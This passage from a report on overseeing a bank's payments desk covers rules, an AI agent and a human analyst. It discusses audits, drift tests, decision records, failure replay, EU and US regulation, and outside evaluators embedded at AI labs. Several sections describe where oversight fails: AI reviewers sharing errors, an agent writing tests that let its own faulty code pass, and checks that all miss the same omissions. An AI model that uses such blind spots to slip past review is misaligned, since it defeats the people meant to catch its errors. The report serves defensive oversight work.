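An instruction to wait needs similar protection in case the agent forgets it. The bank can store the instruction outside the agent's memory and have the payment system refuse any release the analyst hasn't approved.

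### Person to rule: corrections that never reach the owner

When the analyst releases a genuine payment that a rule wrongly referred, she solves the customer's problem, but the rule will still refer the next similar payment. Unless somebody collects her corrections and uses them to correct the rule, the bank repeats the same mistake every day.

The pattern is hard for any one analyst to see. Suppose a larger bank has 12 analysts, and each releases two payments a week that the same faulty rule referred to them. This is a minor nuisance to each analyst, but together they correct the rule's mistakes about 100 times a month. If the software records only "released", the rule's owner gets no information about those mistakes.

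Waymo's recall report describes corrections that did reach the people who could act on them. On 22 September 2025 the company's monitoring detected a single event in which a car slowed for a school bus and then drove on. On the same date, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and a media report of that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In October Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate of such events and found the fault. They finished updating the cars on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. By then, police and school authorities had issued 12 citations.

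The engineers found the cause by looking at a rate, which they could calculate only because someone had recorded the separate events in the same way. A bank can record overrides consistently by storing the rule's name and version with each one, along with a reason from a short list and an optional comment. The software should then add up each rule's overrides across all analysts and send them to the rule's owner. Ten overrides of one rule for the same reason in a month might be enough to open a review. The owner should have to reply within a week, and the analysts should see the reply, because people who never hear back have little incentive to keep explaining their overrides carefully.

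Before changing a rule to match the overrides, the owner should examine a sample of the overridden cases, including their outcome labels where these exist. Overrides can be wrong. On an ordinary day, three of the analyst's 27 overrides release a fraud, and the bail judges' overrides made decisions worse on average. Software that automatically relaxed a rule after ten overrides would build the analysts' mistakes into the rule, and a fraudster who had learned to persuade analysts over the phone could weaken it for everyone.

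If the owner decides to keep the rule, the bank should record the reason and a date to review it again. If the owner has left the bank, the review should go to the deputy named in the inventory, and then to a manager. A review left unanswered for two weeks is a warning that nobody is maintaining a rule that the analysts are correcting by hand.

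## Detecting failures of the whole system

Every part of the payments desk can improve by its own measure while the desk as a whole gets worse. Suppose the agent escalates 60 payments a day to the analyst, and 34 of them are fraudulent. The manager tells the agent to waste less of the analyst's time, and it then escalates 40 a day, of which 30 are fraudulent. The fraudulent share of escalated payments has risen from 57% to 75%, but the analyst now sees four fewer fraudulent payments a day.

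| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's decisions that are right | 468 of 500 (93.6%) | 480 of 500 (96.0%) |
| Analyst's decisions that are right | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Frauds the whole desk misses | 24 | 27 |
| Genuine payments the whole desk blocks | 7 | 6 |

The agent is more accurate because it raises 16 fewer false alarms and misses only four more frauds. But the analyst used to correct nearly all of those false alarms, and nobody checks the payments the agent releases, so the desk now makes 33 errors a day instead of 31.

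Jarmak warns that monitoring can record failures within components but miss those at the boundaries between them. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives an example from an online shop. One agent adds a new order status, "expired", while another updates the customers' software using the old list of statuses. Each change is correct by itself, but the two are incompatible.

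People also adapt to the machines they check. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. A bank that tracked only the analyst's accuracy could see it improve while she corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

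Fraudsters also change their behaviour in response to a company's decisions, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them from genuine customers whose habits change for other reasons. A bank therefore has to measure the whole desk's missed frauds and wrongly blocked payments after it changes any one part.

### When errors coincide

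Suppose a larger bank has an agent and a reviewer check the same 1,000 frauds. The agent misses 5% of them and the reviewer misses 40%. The share that gets past both is:

share both miss = share the agent misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 40% of the frauds the agent missed, and 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% get through. If the reviewer misses 80% of them, 4% get through.

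| Out of 1,000 frauds | Independent errors | Coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misses | 50 | 50 |
| Reviewer misses | 400 | 400 |
| Both miss | 20 | 40 |

Separate tests of the agent and the reviewer would give the same results in both columns. In the second column, the reviewer misses 38% of the frauds the agent caught and 80% of those it missed, which is still 40% overall. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.19, yet twice as many frauds get through as in the first column. At worst, the reviewer would miss every fraud the agent missed, and the bank would be paying for a second check with no benefit.

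Errors coincide partly because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast-screening research in which the growths that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. A shared misunderstanding also makes errors coincide. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that misreads what a program should do, then writes tests based on the same misreading, so the faulty program passes. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading, for example from the first agent's code or notes. At the payments desk, a reviewer who starts from the agent's file could pick up the agent's misunderstanding in the same way.

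### Reviewers that share a model

Adding more reviewers helps little if they make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this as an effective number of reviewers:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten reviewers count as ten independent reviewers if r is 0, but as only one if r is 1, as it would be for ten identical copies of one model.

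Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

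More accurate models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same developer.

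This weakens the case for choosing a reviewer from another developer, but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own developer, because they accepted wrong answers that they also gave themselves. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

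A bank also cannot assume that a leading model will be a competent reviewer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed their own and each other's code, half of which was wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Independent judges also need to be accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together.

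To calculate how many frauds get past both checks, the bank therefore needs the reviewer's miss rate on frauds that the agent missed. If the reviewer misses 32 of 40 such cases, that rate is 80%, regardless of the reviewer's miss rate on all frauds. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes a similar audit for doctors and AI, which a hospital would repeat after every change to the model.

### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

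If the desk releases a payment, the bank may eventually learn whether it was fraudulent. The bank may never learn this about a blocked payment, because any fraud is prevented and a genuine customer may pay another way. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a decision determines whether anyone can find out if it was right. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, to a 1983 paper. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many ill patients they have missed.

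D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the problem using a small-loans company that once hired him as a consultant. When loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. There was no such record when the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because the loan was never made.

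The payments desk would have the same difficulty if it tested a new agent on yesterday's 83 blocked payments. If the new agent would have released ten of them, anywhere from none to all ten could be fraudulent, and more analysis of the same records would not narrow that range.

Treating past decisions as the truth hides the errors in them. In a task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to identify couriers who stole orders. It counted couriers as thieves if the company's risk software had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft, then built models that scored 0.932 out of 1 against those labels. That score mostly measured how well the models reproduced earlier decisions, including the wrong ones. Astra's instructions had recommended this approach, and Astra described the labels as proxies in its note.

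The problem can also reinforce itself. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can give them the wrong picture of fraud. If a type of fraud doesn't look suspicious, insurers never investigate it and so never learn to suspect it.

### Random audits, holdbacks and parallel runs

In a random audit, investigators examine a random sample of cases that would otherwise have gone through automatically. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this with advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff review the requests that a model flags as risky, mixed with a random control group. Staff don't see a risk rating or know whether the model flagged the case. In 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying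 fraud risk as random selection.

Hiding which cases the model chose stops reviewers from being stricter with those cases. But the comparison still relies on the reviewers' decisions, so a fraudster who convinces them counts as genuine in either group.

Audits take up the time that automation was supposed to save. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated audits on past transactions, allowing automatic approval only for groups of payments in which recent audits showed an acceptable error rate. In one set of online purchases, with labels arriving three days late, people had to review these shares of all payments:

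| Share of payments chosen for audit | Share that people review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The company lacked the evidence to automate much when it ran few audits, but running many filled the reviewers' time. The best audit rate differed between datasets and became less favourable as labels took longer to arrive, so a bank would have to find its own rate.

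A company can't learn about blocked payments by auditing released ones. To check the blocked ones, it can use a holdback, exempting a small random share of cases from automatic action. *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a week-long test at Microsoft's online shop. The researchers sampled no more than 3% of transactions, approved all those in the sample that the system had rejected, and waited to see which ones cardholders disputed. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat recommends adding randomness in this way at the payments company Stripe to evaluate current models and train new ones.

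The payments desk's rules block about 1,500 payments in 30 days. If the bank exempts a random 5% of these (75 payments) and eight turn out to be genuine, it can estimate that about 160 of the 1,500 were genuine, because each exempted payment represents 20.

The bank can hold those 75 payments and have an analyst phone the customers. It should not copy Microsoft and let the payments go, because about 67 of them would be frauds against its own customers. Phoning is slightly less reliable, because a customer deceived by a fraudster may sincerely confirm the payment.

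In a parallel run, a new version processes the same cases as the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect. If the two versions disagree on 20 of 500 payments, investigators can concentrate on those 20. A parallel run can't reveal errors that both versions make, or how fraudsters and analysts would adapt to the new version.

A parallel run can't compare an analyst's decisions with and without the agent's files, because once she has judged a payment she can't judge it afresh. To learn whether the files help her, the bank can instead attach them to a random half of her cases. D'Amour describes a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that the bank can measure the difference in errors between the halves this way, even though nobody learns whether the blocked payments were fraudulent. Suppose each half has 1,000 payments and the same unknown number of frauds, F.

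| | With the agent's file | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments released | 960 | 950 |
| Frauds among them, known later | 4 | 9 |
| Frauds blocked | F − 4 | F − 9 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 44 − F | 59 − F |

With the files, she blocks five more frauds and 15 fewer genuine payments, whatever F is. Random assignment makes F equal in the two halves only on average, so a real trial would need enough cases to keep chance differences small.

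### How many cases to audit

An audit that finds no errors does not prove that there are none. If a share p of all cases is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if auditors find no errors in 300 cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The 370 test runs needed for an agent came from a stricter, two-sided version of the same calculation.

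A limit of 1% would still allow four frauds a day among the 440 payments the agent releases. For the fixed rules, 300 cases are far too few. The rules release 9,450 payments a day, of which 15 (0.16%) are fraudulent, so a sample of 300 would contain no fraud 62% of the time. Showing that the rate was below 0.2% would require 1,500 clean cases. Reviewing them would take one analyst 83 days, at 20 minutes per case and six productive hours a day.

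The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she misses 40% of frauds, the upper limit on the fraud rate after a clean audit of 300 payments rises to 1.7%. The sample must also be random, because 300 easy payments would show little about the rest.

The result also reflects the error rate when the audited payments were made, which may have changed since. In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audited payments with an average age of 15 days included 85 frauds, an error rate of 1.3%. The upper estimate was 1.9%, below the limit of 2%, so the system could approve such payments automatically. Of the 2,777 it approved that day, 1.5% later proved fraudulent. But the calculation had assumed that fraud was no more common than when the audited payments were made. If the bank thinks the rate could have risen by 0.2 percentage points since then, it should add that to the upper estimate,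 which would then be 2.1%, too high for automatic approval.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two imperfect checks of the same cases can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists count animals with this method, called capture–recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one check of the desk's decisions finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second check found half of the errors on the first list. If it finds half of all errors, its 30 must be half of 60:

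estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two checks found 50 different errors between them (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten remain unseen.

This estimate works only if the errors one check finds are no more likely than other errors to be found by the second check. If both checks tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 30 more errors that neither check can find, perhaps because both rely on the agent's file. The two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 90, with 40 errors missed by both checks.

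*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how such a blind spot can arise. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A search that the payments agent never made is also an omission, so two reviewers who read only the agent's file could easily both miss it.

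The estimate can also be too high if the checks specialise. For example, if one looks mainly for stolen passwords and the other for false invoices, they will find few of the same errors. But two similar models reviewing the same file are more likely to miss the same errors than to specialise, so the bank should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

The bank can see on the same day, without waiting for outcome labels, whether the payments, the agent's scores, the time people take to decide or the share of overrides have changed. A control chart or CUSUM can track a single count or average. Analysts use drift tests to compare whole distributions, such as today's payment amounts with those from a normal month.

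| Test | What it measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | How far the shares in a set of bands have moved | Depends on how the analyst draws the bands |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions | Flags trivial changes when there are many cases |
| Chi-squared test | Whether counts in categories, such as device types, differ by more than chance | Also flags trivial changes in large samples |
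| Classifier test | Whether a model can tell new cases from old ones | Harder to explain, and needs regular retraining |

The PSI adds up the following for every band, where a is the band's share today and e is its normal share:

(a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose 60% of payments are normally under £100, 30% are between £100 and £1,000, and 10% are larger. Today the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The PSI is 0.018 + 0 + 0.069, or about 0.09. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, so the bank would do nothing even though the share of large payments has doubled.

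The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by contrast, would rightly flag this change. With 10,000 payments in each sample, any gap above about two points is statistically significant, and the share of payments under £100 has moved by ten points. But the test would also flag harmless changes on many ordinary days. The bank therefore needs to decide how large a change matters, as well as whether it is statistically significant.

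The signals are more useful together. If the payments change and the analyst starts overriding the agent more, the agent may be handling a new kind of case badly. If only her decision times and overrides change, the cause is more likely to be the agent or the analyst.

All of these tests can miss wrong data that has the same distribution as correct data. Suppose a fault attaches each receiving account's age to the next payment in the queue. Nearly every payment now has the wrong age, but the day's list of ages is unchanged, so a test of ages alone finds nothing. Solozobov calls this distribution-preserving corruption and notes that most monitoring software tests one input at a time by default. A classifier test that examines several inputs together might detect that new accounts no longer receive the usual kinds of payment. A simpler safeguard is to compare 50 random payments a day with the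 original account records.

Drift can also be harmless. Onnes points out that an unlikely case isn't necessarily abnormal, because when there are many possibilities, each is improbable. Deng proves more generally that, without some assumption about how fraud changes over time, the same unlabelled data are consistent with every automatic decision being right and with every one being wrong. The bank can use drift tests to decide where to audit, but it still has to do the audits.

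### What the decision record must hold

When an audit or a complaint reveals an error, investigators need to reconstruct how it happened. Solozobov divides the decision record into six parts. For a payment, they would contain the following.

| Part | Entry at the payments desk |
|---|---|
| Context | Every input as the desk received it, and when its source last updated it |
| Logic | The versions of the rules, model and instructions, with each search and its result |
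| Boundary | The threshold or permission that allowed the decision |
| Quality | The agent's stated confidence, and any check that failed |
| Override | Who changed the output, what they had seen, and why |
| Time | When each step happened and in what order, stored so that nobody can alter it unnoticed |

Many logs contain too little information to judge a decision, even if engineers can use them to repeat it. For example, engineers could reproduce a release exactly without learning that one of its inputs was out of date, so the record includes the time of each source's last update.

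Keeping a full record of every payment would be expensive, so Solozobov allows for three levels of detail. The desk could keep brief records of the 9,450 payments that the rules release, fuller records of a random sample of them, and complete records of every payment that reaches the agent.

Solozobov also compared how many of the six parts different kinds of system produce by design, without additional logging.

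| System | Parts available by design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Statistical model combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Statistical model with human oversight | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Several AI agents that delegate to one another | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

A model combined with rules scores higher than a model with human oversight because rules automatically leave a record of the threshold and the reason for a referral, while people may not write down why they stepped in. The order therefore doesn't depend only on the degree of automation.

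Solozobov assigned these scores by reasoning about each type of system using his own framework, without examining any company's logs. When he gave half credit for parts that extra logging could supply, the scores became 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The order stayed the same, but a model with human oversight no longer scored almost as low as a group of agents.

The zero also doesn't apply directly to the payments desk, because Solozobov excludes single agents with tightly limited tools. The bank can log everything its agent searched for, found and did, but it can't record exactly why the model chose one action over another, so investigators have to run experiments to find out.

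### Finding which part failed

Suppose the agent releases a fraudulent £1,900 payment, and a second model that reviews its releases agrees. An investigator who reads the record might attribute the failure to the agent not searching further, the reviewer agreeing, or incorrect data that listed the receiving account as 400 days old when it was nine days old.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that investigators can't tell from a finished log whether an event caused a failure or merely accompanied it. To find out, they have to restore the system to its state before the failure and run it again with only the suspected cause changed.

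Agents don't always act the same way twice, so one replay of each version is not enough. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. The bank might get these results from 20 replays of each version:

| What the bank changes | Replays that stop the payment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 20 |
| The agent, to its previous version | 2 of 20 |
| The reviewer, to another developer's model | 3 of 20 |
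| The account's age, to the correct figure | 18 of 20 |

The bank has to run the unchanged replay first to check that it reproduces the failure. If that replay had stopped the payment 15 times out of 20, the original failure would have been bad luck, or the bank would have restored the case incorrectly. Here it does reproduce the failure, and correcting the age nearly always prevents it. The differences between one, two and three could easily be due to chance. The agent and the reviewer failed together because both relied on the same wrong figure, so replacing either of them would have made little difference.

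*ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges that its method can find a change that prevents a failure without finding where the failure began. A rule that sent every payment above £1,000 to an analyst might also have stopped this fraud, but the account data would still be wrong for every smaller payment. Once the bank finds a change that works, it should still find out why the age was out of date.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a failure with two causes. Suppose the data also wrongly showed that the customer had paid this account before, and the agent releases a payment if either the account's age or the payment history looks reassuring. Correcting only one error would not stop the fraud, because the other would still lead the agent to release the payment. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026), replays that changed single events did not recover the complete set of minimal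 repairs in any of 90 constructed cases. If no single change works, the bank should try pairs. Four possible causes make only six pairs, but 20 make 190, so investigators have to use the record to narrow a long list first.

A replay also has to reproduce the conditions of the original run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services as obstacles that a text log can't overcome. By the time of the investigation, the receiving bank may have closed the fraudster's account, which the agent would see if it searched again. The desk can give the agent the stored search results instead, but a corrected agent may run a search that the original didn't. To handle that, the bank needs dated copies of its databases and a test version of the payment system that can't send money.

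Human decisions are the hardest to replay, because an analyst who approved a fraudulent payment now knows it was fraud. The bank can instead seed the case in her colleagues' queues, giving half of them the original file and half a corrected one. If far fewer analysts release the payment with the corrected file than with the original, the fault was in the original file.

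## Who must do the monitoring, and what law and regulators require

A replay can show that a wrong account age let a fraud through, but not who should have noticed the error. Four parties share the job of monitoring the payments desk: the developer of the agent's model, the bank that deploys the agent, the owner of each rule, and the analyst who reviews escalated payments.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see | Should monitor |
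|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, internals and test results | The bank's rules, and how its payments turned out | Changes in behaviour between versions |
| Bank | Payments, logs, overrides and outcome labels | How the developer trained the model, and changes it does not announce | The agent's actions, the analyst's errors and the frauds the whole desk misses |
| Rule owner | The rule's conditions, edits and firing rate | Changes to upstream codes or to the agent's scores, unless somebody reports them | Whether the rule still serves its purpose |
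| Analyst | The agent's file and what the customer tells her | Searches the agent never made, and payments it released | The payment in front of her |

Only the bank can count the frauds that get past the whole desk, so it can't leave that count to a supplier. But it depends on the developer to tell it about changes to the model or its default settings, as the Claude Code episode showed, so its contract should require notice before any such change and a version number with every output. Inside the bank, someone other than the analyst has to run the seeded cases, because she can't count the errors she missed.

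There is no agreed standard for dividing the work this way. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is consistent, how well it serves its users, security, compliance, and effects on society. They describe best practice as still at an early stage and list "who monitors?" among the open questions. They also found that organisations share too little information about incidents and model components. At the payments desk, this would mean that the bank could see the outcomes but the developer would hold the information needed to explain them.

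### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets out who must monitor some systems. It places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds its own agent on a rented model can be both provider and deployer.

The Act's main monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the payments desk's agent. If the same bank also used fixed rules, an agent and an analyst to decide on loans, the lending agent would be high-risk.

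| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Provider | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14: human oversight | Provider, partly through the deployer | An overseer can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
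| 26: use | Deployer | The bank follows the instructions, appoints competent and trained overseers with authority, monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspends use if it finds a serious risk |
| 72: post-market monitoring | Provider | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life |
| 73: serious incidents | Provider | The provider reports within 15 days of learning of an incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

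None of these duties binds the bank yet. They were due to apply to lending systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules. Two new prohibitions and a transparency duty for older systems that generate synthetic content took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, but they do not concern monitoring.

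The Act treats a bank as having met the monitoring duty in Article 26 if the bank follows existing financial rules on internal governance. Those rules concern how a bank manages itself in general, so a bank could follow them without measuring how many of the agent's errors its analysts catch.

Article 73 also leaves out many failures that a bank would want to know about. It covers only serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider would have to report it if an update made the lending agent reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, but probably not if the update made the agent slightly worse at predicting who would repay.

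### When human involvement counts as meaningful

The AI Act does not cover simple rules that people wrote in full, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, can. Since 2018, its Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

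A company can't avoid Article 22 by just having somebody click "approve". Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the company that calculated the score could have argued that only the lender made a decision.

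The payments desk's rules block 50 payments a day without human involvement. Blocking a deposit on a flat could well count as a significant effect, but blocking a £30 purchase probably would not. The analyst's blocks are easier to defend because she can phone the customer and disagree with the agent. The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own rules, which also depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

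### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) defines meaningful oversight more strictly than the 2018 guidance does. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) requires active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. An analyst who reads every file and has full authority, but adds more errors than she removes, might satisfy the 2018 guidance but would fail this test. The EDPS does not offer its definition as a legal interpretation.

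The same document lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act guard against some of them but depend on others.

| Mistaken assumption | How Articles 14 and 26 treat it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in predetermined conditions | Partly guard against it: oversight must also address foreseeable misuse |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Do not address it: the overseer must be able to spot anomalies herself |
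| Automation does not influence human judgement | Guard against it: the overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| A system with a human supervisor makes no automated decisions | Leave the question to the GDPR |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Guard against it: the deployer must give them authority |
| People and machines work better together | Depend on it: nobody has to compare them |
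| Overseers have suitable ways to override the system | Guard against it: the system must allow overrides and a stop |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Depend on it: nobody has to test whether explanations help |
| Oversight can address the system's shortcomings | Depend on it: oversight should reduce risks that other safeguards leave |
| Overseers know what to do | Guard against it: the deployer must choose trained people |
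| Overseers are able to do the task | Partly guard against it: they need competence and support, but there is no limit on their workload |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Do not address it |

A company could comply with the duty on automation bias without improving its decisions. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. But in the Pakistani trial, physicians who had taken a course on AI still did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong. A bank could give every analyst a similar course and see little change in how many wrong answers they accept.

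A law could instead require companies to measure and record how often overseers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, without setting a pass mark. Regulators could then ask why a company kept a reviewer whose work made its decisions worse. This would be better than requiring overseers to catch a minimum share of errors planted as a test, because a single minimum would suit few systems and would tempt companies to choose easy test cases.

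### Two American regimes

American banks have had guidance on monitoring their statistical models since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, sound practice includes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and checking whether it still performs well as products, customers and markets change. Banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

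Yet the guidance leaves out nearly all of the payments desk. Its definition of a model excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. If the desk added a conventional statistical fraud score, the guidance would cover the score but not the agent that read it.

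The guidance is also unenforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which would be a first step towards filling the gap.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific answer to the problem of AI that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.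 A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, including the results that the new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

A bank could write a similar plan with the supplier of its AI agent. The plan could let the supplier replace the model after testing the new version on 300 past frauds and 1,000 genuine payments, if it escalated at least as many of the frauds as the current version and no more of the genuine payments. The supplier would need the bank's approval before making any other change. Such a plan would have caught some of the silent changes to Claude Code, provided it covered default settings and memory as well as the model.

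The FDA's approach works best when a manufacturer can predict what will change, and it covers only the manufacturer's changes. If a hospital assigns the device's alerts to less experienced staff, the device may become less safe even though the manufacturer has followed its plan.

### Outside evaluators inside AI laboratories

A bank that rents a model must trust much of what the developer reports about it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Both had pledged independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

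Anthropic gave METR the widest access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose METR, while banks can't choose their examiners.

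OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, and two of them have published fairly detailed terms. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, will examine training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, includes Apollo's terms on publication. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, under terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

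| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their full reasoning, and selected tests and records |
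| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with staff it has not approved in advance | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

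All three can publicly explain how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

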